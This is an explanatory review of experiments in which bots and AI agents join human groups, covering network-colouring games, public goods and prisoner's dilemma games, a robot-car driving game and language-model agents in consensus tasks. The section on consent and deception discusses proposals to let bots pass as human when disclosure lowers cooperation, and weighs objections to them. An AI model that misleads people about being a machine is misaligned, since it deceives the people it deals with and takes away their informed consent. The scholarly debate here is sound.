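# Human–machine co-behaviour: experiments with bots and AI agents in human groups

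## What human–machine co-behaviour means and how it is tested

Human–machine co-behaviour is behaviour that arises when humans and machines in one system influence each other, such as driverless and human-driven cars on the same streets, or people and trading programs in the same market. Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues introduced the term in *Machine behaviour* (*Nature*, 2019). The 23 authors, from fields including computer science, economics and animal behaviour, argued that scientists should study machines much as they study animals, by observation and experiment in the environments where the machines operate. They included both simple and complex algorithms as machines. They also warned that studying a machine's behaviour does not make the machine responsible for it, just as the owner, not the dog, is responsible when a dog bites a passer-by.

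### The 2019 research programme

Rahwan and colleagues sorted this research by scale. At the smallest scale, researchers study a single machine. They might check whether an algorithm that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending behaves oddly when new cases differ from its training data. The next scale covers collectives of machines, such as trading programs, which react to one another faster than human traders can. Their interactions have contributed to sudden, unintended market crashes. The largest scale covers hybrid systems, in which machines and people interact.

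Within the hybrid scale, influence can run in either direction. Machines shape human behaviour when a dating site's matching algorithm affects who meets whom, or when a news filter changes what people believe. Humans shape machine behaviour when they write the code, choose the training data and give feedback. Researchers often study one direction at a time because it is convenient. But Rahwan and colleagues pointed out that most AI systems work among people, where influence runs in both directions at once. They reserved "co-behaviour" for this case.

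Most of their examples were open questions, such as how traffic patterns will change once large numbers of driverless cars mix with human drivers, and how trading patterns change when people and algorithms trade with each other. They also discussed the automation of work, where a machine may make a person more efficient, as in robot-aided surgery, or replace the person, as in driverless delivery. They did not predict which effect would prevail in the long run.

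The article could cite only two laboratory results on co-behaviour: simple bots had helped people coordinate, and bots had cooperated with people about as well as people cooperate with each other. It called for studies of feedback loops outside the laboratory, where people use an algorithm to make decisions that then become training data for the same algorithm. It also called for studies of long-run dynamics, especially how the presence of intelligent machines changes the way people deal with one another.

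Many laboratory experiments in this field test how machines shape human behaviour inside a group, and only some test co-behaviour in the full sense, where people and machines influence each other. A bot, in this literature, is a software agent that acts in a game or group by itself, usually by following a fixed rule or a simple learning algorithm. A group with both human and machine members is a hybrid group. If a bot makes the same move in every round, people react to it but it never reacts to them. A bot that copies or averages the moves of others does respond within the game, though its rule stays as the programmer wrote it.

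### Coordination problems and social dilemmas

Whether a bot helps a group depends on what the group is trying to do. In a coordination problem, everyone wants the same outcome, but people must fit their choices together to reach it. The standard example is choosing which side of the road to drive on, where either side works and no driver gains by departing from what the others do. *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on mixed groups and networks, also covers coordination problems in which people need to make different choices, such as avoiding a crowded road. Groups fail at coordination problems because nobody can see the whole arrangement, or because they settle on a poor one that no member can improve alone.

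In a social dilemma, each person gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment* (Pfattheicher and Keller, 2014) gives the example of picnickers in a public park. Taking rubbish home is a nuisance, so each visitor is better off leaving it, but if everyone does, the park is ruined. Better information about what others are doing would not help, because the problem lies in the incentives. It might make things worse, since a visitor who sees that the park is clean can litter and still enjoy a mostly clean park.

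The border between coordination and cooperation is less clear than the definitions suggest. Tsvetkova and colleagues list the game of Chicken under coordination, although each player would prefer the other to give way. The distinction still matters for interpreting the evidence. Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, caution that a claim well established for one type of task may be untested for another. For example, evidence that a bot can get a group out of a bad arrangement does not show that it can make selfish people generous.

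The simplest social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma, a game for two in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In the version in Runestone Academy's textbook chapter *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player therefore gets more by defecting, whether the other cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). But if both players defect for this reason, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would have got by both cooperating.

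Repeating the game changes the calculation because players can reward or punish a partner's earlier moves, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains. A partner playing tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the other player's last move. Over four rounds with this partner, someone who always cooperates earns 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 12, while someone who always defects earns 5 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 8. If both players know which round is the last, defecting in that round again earns more because no later move can punish it, and the same reasoning then applies to the round before. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mathematician John Nash distinguished games with a fixed number of rounds from games of indefinite length in his comments on an early experiment, and noted that an indefinite game amounts to one with a fixed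 chance of ending after each round.

For larger groups, experimenters mostly use the public goods game, a social dilemma in which players pay into a common pot that the experimenter multiplies and shares out equally. In Pfattheicher and Keller's version, four players hold 20 money units each and the multiplier is 1.6. If all four pay in everything, the pot of 80 grows to 128 and each player ends with 32. If one pays nothing and the other three pay in full, the pot of 60 grows to 96 and everyone receives 24. The player who paid nothing also keeps the original 20 and so ends with 44, while the others end with 24.

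| Players who pay in all 20 | Pot after multiplying | Each payer ends with | Each non-payer ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 128 | 32 | – |
| 3 | 96 | 24 | 44 |
| 2 | 64 | 16 | 36 |
| 1 | 32 | 8 | 28 |
| 0 | 0 | – | 20 |

Each unit contributed brings the group 1.6 units, but the contributor gets back only a quarter of that, 0.4. The game is a dilemma whenever the multiplier is greater than 1, so that the group gains from a contribution, but smaller than the number of players, so that the contributor loses.

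Arechar, Gächter and Molleman (2017), in *Conducting interactive experiments online*, ran this game for ten rounds with students in a laboratory and with workers recruited over the internet. Online groups contributed more, but in both settings contributions fell at a similar rate from round to round, and people's contributions depended strongly on what their group had contributed. Experimenters studying co-behaviour add a machine to groups that behave this way. A bot that contributes generously could in principle slow the decline, because people who see a larger pot may contribute more.

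### What experimenters vary

The rule the machine follows is the easiest thing for experimenters to change. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, put one bot into a public goods game with three people and gave each player 100 tokens per round. In some groups the bot always contributed all 100, in others it contributed nothing, and in the rest it matched the group's average from the previous round.

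A bot's position matters when people interact through a network, because each participant deals only with certain neighbours. Some networks have hubs, members with far more ties than the rest, and an experimenter can place a bot in a hub or at the edge. In research on cooperation, Tsvetkova and colleagues found that the best place depends on the network. Bots have more effect when spread out in networks where everyone has a similar number of ties, and more effect at the centre where a few members hold most of the ties. *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* lists group size, payoffs and the agents' appearance among the features its experiments did not explore.

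Disclosure means telling people that a partner or group member is a machine. It can be partial. In one treatment of *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, three people played with three artificial agents and knew that some group members were agents, but not which ones. The experimenters wanted people to respond only to the other players' actions.

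Disclosure matters because a machine can affect a group in several ways, which Tsvetkova and colleagues distinguish. A hidden bot can change a group's results by acting as a person would not, even if nobody treats it differently. Once people know about the bot, they may cooperate with it less or exploit it more. People who know or suspect that machines are present may also behave differently towards other people. To separate these effects, the review recommends comparing hybrid networks with human-only and machine-only ones, and known bots with hidden ones.

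An experiment that compares how people play with humans and with openly declared bots cannot separate the effect of the bot's behaviour from the effect of its label. Suppose participants cooperate with human partners in 50% of rounds and with declared bots in 40%. The bots may have played badly, or they may have played well but received less cooperation because they were labelled as bots. If participants cooperate with the same bot in 60% of rounds when they believe it is human, the second explanation is right. The bot's behaviour raised cooperation by 10 percentage points compared with a human partner's, and the label lowered it by 20.

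The full design therefore varies both what the partner is and what participants are told about it. Some participants play with a human and others with a bot, and in each group some are told that the partner is a human and others that it is a bot. In *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) cite a repeated prisoner's dilemma that Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues ran this way in 2019, and explain that the design separates a machine's performance from the effect of seeing it as artificial. Simpler designs keep the machine the same and change only what it is called. In *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions*, all the opponents were bots, but some participants read about "Bots" and others about "Players".

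False labels can make participants distrust later experiments. Experimental economists prohibit deception, as Arechar and colleagues note, and their laboratories cultivate a reputation for honesty so that participants believe the instructions. Online, economists share their participants with researchers from disciplines that allow deception. Some of those participants will have been deceived before and may not believe a label, in which case they have not really received the treatment.

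Mutzner and colleagues used such a design in groups of four. The fourth player was always a program, but half the groups heard that it was human and half that it was an AI. Because human–machine pairs had often cooperated less than human pairs, the researchers expected the AI label to reduce contributions. They found no significant difference, and an equivalence test put any effect of the label below 5 tokens out of 100. People responded mainly to the group's total contribution in the previous round. Such a design can mislead if participants doubt what they are told. Of the 236 participants, 44 said afterwards that they had at some point doubted the description of their group, but excluding them did not change the findings.

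Labels may still matter in groups. Participants saw only the total contribution, not what each member gave, so they could not single out the AI for blame or reward. The researchers stress this limit and suggest that the effect of the label might return if people could see what the AI did.

### Pairs and groups

Experiments like this one are in the minority. Tsvetkova and colleagues complained in 2024 that existing fields treat machines as media or study how machines make decisions, and neglect their interactions with humans in groups. In 2026, Yasseri and colleagues wrote that much of the literature still concerns one person interacting with one system.

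Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, reviewed 53 experimental papers on human–AI teams and found that 34 of them paired one human with one AI. All the larger teams had either several people with one AI or one person with several AIs. The search covered only papers that use the phrase "human-AI team", so their result is weak evidence about economic games or network experiments. Pairs are also the norm in research on human–robot interaction. *The Individual-Targeting Assumption* (2026) cites a survey by Schneiders and colleagues in which only 28% of 587 papers went beyond pairs. It adds that even robots placed in groups often address one person at a time, so the interaction is still between a pair.

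Part of the reason is that everyone in an online group game must play at the same time, so one person who leaves can end the session for all. A study that pairs each person with a bot loses only the person who quits. Mutzner and colleagues started with 310 people and had 246 left at the end of the public goods game. Because group members influence one another, each group counts as one independent observation. The 246 people therefore provide 82 observations, or about 14 for each of the six combinations of label and rule.

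Studying pairs leaves out much of what defines a group. With only one human present, a machine cannot change how people treat each other, and it has no meaningful position in a network. Reciprocity also differs, because a player in a prisoner's dilemma can punish a defecting partner without hurting anyone else, whereas someone who stops contributing to a common pot because of one free-rider also hurts the members who contributed. Hemmatian and colleagues conclude that the field still lacks a formal account of how findings about individuals and pairs scale up to groups.

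## Machines that help or hinder coordination between people

A few simple bots can help people solve a coordination problem. The main evidence comes from a network-colouring game. In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) recruited 4,000 people online for 230 games, each on a new network of 20 positions, or nodes. Each player controlled one node and could make it green, orange or purple at any time. The group succeeded once no two linked nodes had the same colour.

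### The colour game

Players had five minutes, and the game was hard because they saw only their own colour and those of their direct neighbours. Three colours were always enough, but some networks had thousands of correct colourings and others had only six. Each person received $2 for taking part, plus a bonus of up to $3 that shrank as time passed. If any conflict (two linked nodes of the same colour) remained after five minutes, nobody got the bonus, so players had no reason to compete.

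In 180 of the games, three bots took the place of three people, and the researchers did not tell the other players. Every 1.5 seconds, about as long as a person takes to react, each bot switched to the colour least common among its neighbours, or kept its colour if no other was less common. Depending on the game, the bots ignored this rule 0%, 10% or 30% of the time and picked one of the three colours at random, which the researchers call noise. The bots occupied the three nodes with the most links (central), the three with the fewest (peripheral) or three random nodes. The three levels of noise and three positions gave nine conditions, with 20 games in each.

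All-human groups solved 20 of 30 games, with a median time of 232.4 seconds. With central bots that chose at random 10% of the time, groups solved 17 of 20 games and the median fell to 103.1 seconds. Both medians include unsolved games as 300 seconds.

### Why random moves can help

An invented example, simpler than the real networks, shows why noise can help. Players A and B are neighbours, and both are green. Each also has two orange and two purple neighbours, and these eight players have no other links. The only conflict is between A and B. If A turns orange, it no longer clashes with B but clashes with two orange neighbours instead, so the number of conflicts rises from one to two. The same happens if A turns purple or if B switches to either colour. The other eight players have no conflict and so no reason to move, which means the group stays stuck if everyone avoids moves that add conflicts.

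If A turns orange anyway, its two orange neighbours each have a conflict. A is their only neighbour, so each can remove the conflict by turning green or purple. Once both have changed, no conflict remains.

The stuck position is a local minimum, where no single change reduces the number of conflicts although a better arrangement exists. Shirado and Christakis found such positions in human-only games. In one game, after 105 seconds, every player already had one of the least common colours among their neighbours, yet a conflict remained. Human-only groups were most likely to succeed when their best-connected players occasionally made a move that increased conflicts.

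Too much noise also causes problems, because neighbours need time to respond. If A is a bot, its rule returns it to green after 1.5 seconds unless at least one orange neighbour has changed by then. A bot with 10% noise departs from its rule in about one decision in 15, or roughly once every 22 seconds, since a third of its random picks match the rule anyway. With 30% noise, it departs from the rule about every 7 or 8 seconds, and a new random move may undo a repair that its neighbours have just made.

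### How the bots changed play between people

The bots also affected people who were not their neighbours. Shirado and Christakis found that people in human-only games chose a colour that increased the conflicts around them at about 4% of opportunities. Central bots without noise made people less likely to do this, and players with a moderate number of links then stayed stuck for longer. Central bots with 30% noise made people more erratic across the network, including at its edge.

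With 10% noise, people near the centre made more of these moves and people at the edge made fewer. Conflicts that no single move could remove ended sooner, even between two people who had no bot as a neighbour. However, the noisier the bots were, the less satisfied players were with their neighbours' play.

In another 20 games, the researchers used no bots but fixed the colours of the three central nodes to match a known solution. Groups solved 18 of these games, with a median time of 133.1 seconds, and the results did not differ significantly from those of the games with 10% noise. This method requires someone to know the whole network and work out a solution beforehand, because fixing the three colours at random would have made about 62% of such networks impossible to solve. The bots used only their neighbours' colours.

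### How strong the evidence is

The result rests on one of nine bot conditions. The full results are less tidy than the headline comparison:

| Position of the bots | No noise | 10% noise | 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 12 of 20 solved; 170.6 s | 17 of 20 solved; 103.1 s | 10 of 20 solved; 298.1 s |
| Random | 9 of 20 solved; 300.0 s | 11 of 20 solved; 269.1 s | 10 of 20 solved; 297.3 s |
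| Peripheral | 10 of 20 solved; 267.2 s | 13 of 20 solved; 159.3 s | 14 of 20 solved; 70.6 s |

In seven of the nine conditions with bots, groups solved a smaller share of games than the 67% that people solved alone, though none of these seven differences was significant. The median solution time was shortest with peripheral bots at 30% noise, which does not fit the idea that bots need a central position and a little noise. Groups in that condition still failed to solve six games, and their solution times did not differ significantly from those of people alone (P = 0.285). With 20 games per condition, and networks that varied in difficulty, chance can produce large differences.

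For central bots with 10% noise, comparing solution times with the control gave P = 0.015. If these bots made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear in about 1.5% of such experiments. But the researchers made nine such comparisons and did not correct the P value for this. Nine independent tests of bots that had no effect would produce at least one P value below the usual 0.05 threshold 37% of the time. The simplest correction, multiplying the P value by nine, gives 0.135, which is not significant.

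Two further analyses make the finding more credible. A single test across all ten conditions, with and without bots, found that solution times differed (P = 0.024), though not which conditions differed. When the researchers accounted for how many correct colourings each network had, the P value for central bots with 10% noise fell to 0.005, just low enough to remain significant after the correction. These bots helped most in networks with few solutions. The evidence that they sped groups up is therefore fairly good, but the specific combination of 10% noise and central positions needs to be tested in a new experiment.

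The researchers also ran 20 more games, with 340 new people, in which labels showed players which neighbours were bots. The networks were the same, and the bots again had central positions and 10% noise. One player reported changing colour continually so that the bots could find a colour that suited their other neighbours. The typical solution time was 153.4 seconds, against 103.1 when the bots were hidden, but the difference was not significant (P = 0.435). With so few games, a real slowdown could easily have gone undetected, so the result does not show that labelled and hidden bots work equally well.

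The payment rule also limits how far the result generalises. In *Occasional errors can benefit coordination*, Gächter (2017) points out that people in supply chains or large organisations often have local incentives as well as a common goal. A department that already works smoothly with its neighbours may refuse to disrupt its own work to fix a problem elsewhere. In the colour game, an extra conflict did not reduce a player's pay unless it delayed the whole group. Gächter suggests adding local incentives to the network experiment.

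### Which kinds of randomness work

In *Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents*, Jones, Pauls and Fu (2021) compared different ways of adding randomness to agents' choices. They used simulations with no human participants, on networks that needed only two colours. Most versions mixed agents that always tried to reduce conflicts with agents that sometimes chose at random.

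Under the "randomness-first" rule, an agent may make a random choice at any time, even without a conflict. Under "memory-0", it may do so only when it has a conflict that it cannot remove by changing colour. "Memory-1" also requires that none of the agent's neighbours changed colour in the previous cycle, which gives their latest changes time to take effect.

The simplest network that can get stuck has six nodes: two linked nodes in the middle, each with two outer neighbours. Starting from random colours, agents without noise get stuck in 29 of 120 cases, or about 24%. Under randomness-first, a random agent at any of the six nodes can free the network. Under the memory rules, only the two middle agents can, because the outer agents have no conflict and never move. If each agent has a probability *r* of being a random type, the chance that the network stays stuck is approximately:

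- 29/120 × (1 − *r*)⁶ under randomness-first;
- 29/120 × (1 − *r*)² under the memory rules.

At *r* = 0.15, the share of bots in the 2017 games, this gives about 9% for randomness-first and 17% for the memory rules. Randomness-first is therefore the better choice when only a few members are random, and Shirado and Christakis gave their bots this rule. When nearly all agents were random, the memory-1 rule did best. It almost always led to a solution in networks of both 50 and 500 nodes, whereas randomness-first often failed in the larger networks when agents had few links.

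Jones and colleagues thus offer a reason why three bots among 20 players could have had such a large effect. They caution that their six-node calculation does not apply to networks with three colours, where the structures that cause gridlock are larger and more complex.

### Bots that change who is linked to whom

Bots can also change whom people interact with. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (2020), Shirado and Christakis ran a public goods game with 1,024 people in 64 networks. In each of 30 rounds, a player could pay 5 cents per neighbour to give every neighbour 10 cents, or pay nothing. After each round, the software let some players make or cut a link, and showed them whether the other person had just cooperated.

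In the main experiment, most groups consisted of 16 people and 16 bots, with each bot linked to one person. Some types of bot always cooperated and also offered their human neighbour an extra chance to change a link with another person. The neighbour could refuse. The effect depended on what the bots offered:

| What the bots offered | People cooperating in the first round | People cooperating in the last round |
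|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| A change to a randomly chosen link | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| A new link to a cooperator | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| Cutting a link to a defector | 60.4% | 79.4% |

Introducing people to cooperators also gave defectors new people to exploit. Cutting links to defectors let cooperators form clusters, where they eventually earned more than the defectors did. Bots that only set an example, by always cooperating or playing tit-for-tat without offering changes to links, did not stop cooperation from declining. Random offers to change links kept cooperation steady, so part of the benefit may have come from more frequent chances to change partners.

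Each condition had only eight groups, and the groups whose bots offered to cut links happened to start with the lowest cooperation. Even so, they finished 43 percentage points above the groups without bots. The benefit remained when people knew which neighbours were bots and which offers came from them.

In a second experiment, a single bot with five links also raised cooperation among 16 people. The bot cut its links to defectors and linked to cooperators, then suggested that the cooperators drop any defecting neighbours. If a cooperator had no defecting neighbours, the bot suggested a new link to another cooperator. Later in the game, these introductions made up more than half of its interventions, although they had failed when bots used them with everyone from the start.

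### Automated steering and turn-taking

Machines can also remove the need for people to coordinate. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) had 300 people in 150 pairs drive small robot cars over the internet. Each pair's cars approached each other on a single-lane road, and each driver earned up to $1.50 per round for reaching the far end quickly. A driver who left the road to let the other pass lost 75% of their speed. If the cars crashed, neither driver earned anything that round.

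This is a game of Chicken. Over ten rounds with the same partner, drivers can share the cost of giving way by taking turns. In the main experiment, 120 pairs drove with no assistance, automatic emergency braking, automatic emergency steering or both. Half the pairs could also send two fixed messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" The table gives the share of rounds in which drivers gave way as part of a turn-taking sequence:

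| Assistance | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Steering | 0% | 0% |
| Braking and steering | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Automatic braking slowed the cars and gave drivers more time to decide. Without messages, it raised the share of rounds in which exactly one driver gave way from 34.6% to 48.6%. With automatic steering, that share fell to 4.7%. A driver could go straight without risking a head-on crash, because the car would swerve at the last moment if the other driver did not give way. Most drivers sped up and relied on the car to swerve.

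Automatic steering reduced turn-taking but not earnings. Among pairs with messages, drivers with automatic steering earned 65.4 cents per round, against 55.8 cents for those without assistance. They earned more than even the unassisted pairs who took turns, and they crashed less. Shirado and colleagues describe the difference in earnings as the price unassisted drivers paid for the chance to reciprocate, but drivers could not choose between the two systems. The loss of turn-taking is harmful only if turn-taking is valuable in itself, or if people will need it where no machine can help.

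The researchers used a further 30 pairs to test whether the effect lasted. In half of them, automatic steering came on after the fifth round, and drivers soon gave way less. In the other half, it went off after the fifth round, but drivers did not give way significantly more often than would be expected had it stayed on. This suggests a spillover, in which dealing with a machine changes how people treat each other. But these 15 pairs had never driven together without assistance before it went off, and they had only five rounds left. The result shows that turn-taking was slow to develop after the assistance ended, but provides little evidence about how long an established habit would take to return.

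Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025), in *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, compared robot cars with virtual ones, using 120 pairs of people. Nobody took turns under automatic steering with either kind of car. When automatic steering was absent, drivers of virtual cars took turns in 15.3% of rounds without messages and 17.3% with them. The robot-car results closely match those from 2023 and may include some of the same sessions, so the virtual-car results are the clearer new evidence.

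### What separates help from harm

The 2023 driving study attributes the difference to whether a machine supports human decisions or replaces them. This fits braking and steering well but does not explain the other experiments. Cooperation collapsed even though the bots that introduced people to cooperators left every decision to people, and groups in the colour game did well although the fixed nodes took three decisions away from people.

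The incentives that a machine leaves in place better explain whether it helps or hinders coordination. In the colour game, everyone's bonus still depended on the whole group, so people had good reason to respond when a bot disturbed a stuck arrangement. Cutting links to defectors made cooperation pay better. Automatic steering removed the risk of a crash, which had been the main reason to give way.

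Incentives also don't fully explain how drivers behaved. When cars had both braking and steering assistance, the automatic swerve took longer than swerving by hand, so taking turns again gave the best payoff. Drivers gave way about as often as unassisted drivers, but even when they could send messages, they took turns in only 5.3% of rounds. They also used messages less often, in 17.7% of cases compared with 42.3% without assistance. The researchers suggest that drivers may no longer have seen avoiding a crash as a problem they had to solve together.

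The number of machines may matter too, especially if they all behave alike. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) mixed people with language-model agents. Over 40 rounds, randomly paired members described the same abstract shape and then saw each other's description. The researchers measured agreement by how similar the group's final descriptions were. Compared with an all-human group, agreement was 8% higher when agents made up an eighth of the group, but 23% lower at a third and 14.5% lower at half. At three quarters, it was again slightly higher than in the all-human group.

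The agents started with similar descriptions and changed them less than people did. At intermediate shares of agents, neither side fully adapted to the other. When the researchers told the agents in the one-third condition to stick more firmly to their own descriptions, agreement fell by a further 9.6%. The condition with the fewest agents had only three, which implies a single group of 24, so differences between groups could explain part of the pattern. Groups with high agreement also used different words depending on whether people or agents led. Where people led, the shared descriptions included words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the group with three quarters agents settled on terms such as "triangle" and "square".

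## Bots as partners in games of cooperation

People often cooperate less with a partner they believe to be a machine, even when the machine plays at least as well as a person would. Yasseri and colleagues call this machine penalty a recurrent finding. The evidence for it is good in two-player games, but mixed when the machine is one member of a group.

### The disclosure experiment

In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues recruited 698 people online for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each person played at least 50 rounds with the same partner, either another participant or a bot. The researchers told some participants the truth about their partner and told the others the opposite:

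| | Told "human" | Told "bot" |
|---|---|---|
| Partner was human | 170 people | 180 people |
| Partner was a bot | 160 people | 188 people |

People cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% with humans, regardless of what they had been told. This gap developed during the game, because cooperation between people declined while cooperation with bots held steady.

People cooperated more with bots that passed as human than with real humans, but telling them that their partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, which put it below the level between humans. By the end of the game, people cooperated with declared bots as much as with each other, but only because cooperation between people had fallen so far.

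The label made no significant difference in the first round, but it did in the second and third, even after the researchers accounted for the partner's earlier moves. The penalty may therefore come more from how people respond to a supposed machine's moves than from how they open the game.

The researchers also tried to remove the penalty with advice. They told another 190 people that their partner was a bot, and that people seemed to do better when they treated the bot like a human. These participants behaved much like those who knew their partner was a bot but received no advice.

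### How the bot's play changed

The bot used a learning algorithm called S++. In *Cooperating with machines* (2018), Crandall, Oudah and colleagues compared it with 24 other algorithms across many two-player games, and only S++ performed near the top on every measure. It switches between ready-made strategies, called experts. Some experts aim for a particular pattern of play and punish a partner who departs from it, while others aim for the same pattern without punishing. One expert learns from the partner's moves.

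S++ chooses between experts using an aspiration level, the payoff per round that it treats as satisfactory:

1. It estimates the highest payoff each expert could achieve, and rules out those that fall short of the aspiration level.
2. It picks one of the remaining experts and follows it for *m* rounds. If the payoffs are satisfactory, it keeps its strategy, and otherwise it explores others.
3. It moves the aspiration level towards the average payoff it has just received. The new level is λᵐ × the old level + (1 − λᵐ) × the average payoff, where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the level changes.

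In the disclosure experiment, the aspiration level started at 3, the payoff from mutual cooperation. Suppose λᵐ is 0.9 and both players keep defecting, earning 1 each per round. The level then falls to 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. Experts that could never earn 3 may now qualify, so S++ becomes less likely to pursue mutual cooperation. In practice, the algorithm rewards cooperation, forgives some lapses and punishes prolonged defection.

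Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found that S++'s aspiration level fell as it played with people, and fell further when they knew it was a bot. This is co-behaviour in the full sense, because people who distrusted the bot defected more, which lowered its payoffs and then its aspiration level, and so made it less likely to seek mutual cooperation.

This feedback makes the ten-point penalty harder to interpret, because changes in the bot's play may explain some of the gap in later rounds. Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, avoided this problem by having the same non-learning programs play under both labels, "bot" and "human". In two experiments, participants who had not yet defected were about one and a half times as likely to defect in any given round if they believed their partner was a bot. Participants also increasingly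 exploited bots that always cooperated, more than they exploited supposed humans who played the same way.

### Consent and deception

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues argue that the people who interact with bots must decide whether bots may pass as human when disclosure would make cooperation worse, because imposing that choice on them would violate their autonomy and dignity. But a bot cannot ask for permission at the start of an interaction, since asking would reveal that it is a bot. People would instead have to agree in advance to a general policy that lets machines deceive them in some circumstances.

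The researchers compare this to blind auditions, in which orchestras hide musicians from the jury to keep prejudice out of the decision. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because blind auditions make hiring fairer as well as more efficient, whereas people have no duty to be fair to machines. The comparison is also weak because the jury knows that it cannot see the musician, while a person deceived by a bot has a false belief about who their partner is.

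One objection is that deceiving people wrongs them even when they benefit from it. Someone who cooperates with a supposed human has not agreed to cooperate with a machine, and a higher payoff does not make up for the lack of agreement. Advance consent resolves this objection only for the people who gave it, so a majority vote would not be enough.

A policy of letting bots pass as human might also weaken the benefit meant to justify it. People who had accepted the policy would know that any partner might be a bot, whereas the researchers told participants that their partner was human. The experiment therefore does not show that hidden bots would keep their advantage under such a policy.

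Article 50 of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people are told they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious from context.

### Whether the penalty holds in groups

*Reputation-based reciprocity in human–bot and human–human networks* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) found a penalty in networks of two people and two bots. The four players formed a ring, and each could give up to 10 tokens to the next player, for whom the tokens doubled in value. Before deciding, players saw how much their recipient had just given to someone else. The bots gave exactly as much as their recipient had given. Some of the 2,192 participants knew which players were bots, while the rest believed everyone was human.

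Participants who knew about the bots gave 0.54 fewer tokens per round than those who did not. They cared about their own reputation as much as the others did, but thought that bots deserved help less. The reduction came from people whose recipient was a bot. The study's estimates imply that when the recipient was the other human, the two groups' giving differed by only about 0.02 tokens.

Mutzner and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear effect of the label in their public goods game. The title of the August 2026 version of their paper limits the claim to "anonymous aggregate feedback", or group totals. The two experiments differ in several ways:

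| | Harrell and Traeger | Mutzner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,192 | 236 |
| Group | 2 people, 2 bots | 3 people, 1 bot |
| What participants saw | What their recipient had given | The group's total contribution |
| Who benefited from giving | One known recipient | The whole group |
| Effect of the label, as a share of the endowment | −5.4% (95% interval: −7.3% to −3.5%) | −0.4% (90% interval: −3.75% to 2.95%) |

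Sample size alone does not seem to explain the difference, because the smaller study's interval, taken at face value, rules out an effect as large as the 5.4% in the larger one. That interval is probably too narrow, though, because the statistical model does not account for the influence that members of the same group had on one another. The model also holds the previous round's contributions constant, which leaves out any effect of the label that built up over earlier rounds. The researchers had not preregistered the equivalence test, so they had not committed to its 5% limit before collecting the data.

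Feedback is a more convincing explanation. In the ring, people could give less to a bot without directly hurting anyone else, whereas in the public goods game they could not single out the supposed AI. Even the bot's strategy made no significant difference to contributions, so it is not surprising that the fourth player's label had little effect.

Mutzner and colleagues also suggest that a human majority may protect a group from the penalty. Nobody has yet settled the matter by showing individual contributions to some groups and only totals to others in otherwise identical games.

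### Spillovers to other people

Bots can also change how people treat one another. In a second experiment, Harrell and Traeger asked 1,985 people to make 16 decisions about giving away a token, and always told them truthfully who was a bot. In some decisions, participants first learned how another person had behaved. They gave to 68% of people who had helped a human and 63% of those who had helped a bot. They gave to 16% of people who had refused to help a human and 22% of those who had refused to help a bot. Participants thus rewarded people less for helping a bot than for helping a human, and punished them less for refusing to help a bot.

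Harrell and Traeger tested whether playing with a bot affects how people treat the next person they meet. Across two experiments, 4,171 people made 83,411 decisions. Each participant played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a program labelled "bot" or "human", then ten rounds with a real person. The program always cooperated, always defected, chose at random or played tit-for-tat.

Participants who believed their first partner was a bot cooperated less with the real person afterwards. The odds ratio was 0.48 in the first experiment and 0.74 in the second. A ratio of 0.74 means someone who would otherwise cooperate half the time would cooperate about 43% of the time.

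The second experiment gives better evidence. In the first, people who had played with a "bot" were more likely to doubt that their next partner was real, which could explain their caution. The researchers also paired people from the same condition, so two people who had both faced a hostile bot might then meet. Random pairing in the second experiment removed the overall difference in suspicion, but a smaller spillover remained.

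People also cooperated more with the next person after playing with a partner that used tit-for-tat or always cooperated. In the second experiment, this benefit faded by about the fifth round. After playing with a partner that always defected, people cooperated less and less with the next person as the new game went on. The researchers found no significant difference between partners labelled "bots" and those labelled "humans" in how strongly these habits carried over, so a cooperative bot may offset some of the harm done by its label.

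Reduced empathy may partly explain the spillover. In the second experiment, people reported less empathy for a bot partner before the game began, and adjusting for this moved the odds ratio from 0.74 to 0.82. But the researchers only measured empathy and did not vary it, so the link may not be causal.

Everyone had a first partner, real or supposed, so the experiments show that people are less cooperative after playing with a bot than after playing with a partner they believed was human. Whether they are also less cooperative than they would have been with no earlier partner remains untested. The result therefore applies most directly where a machine replaces a person.

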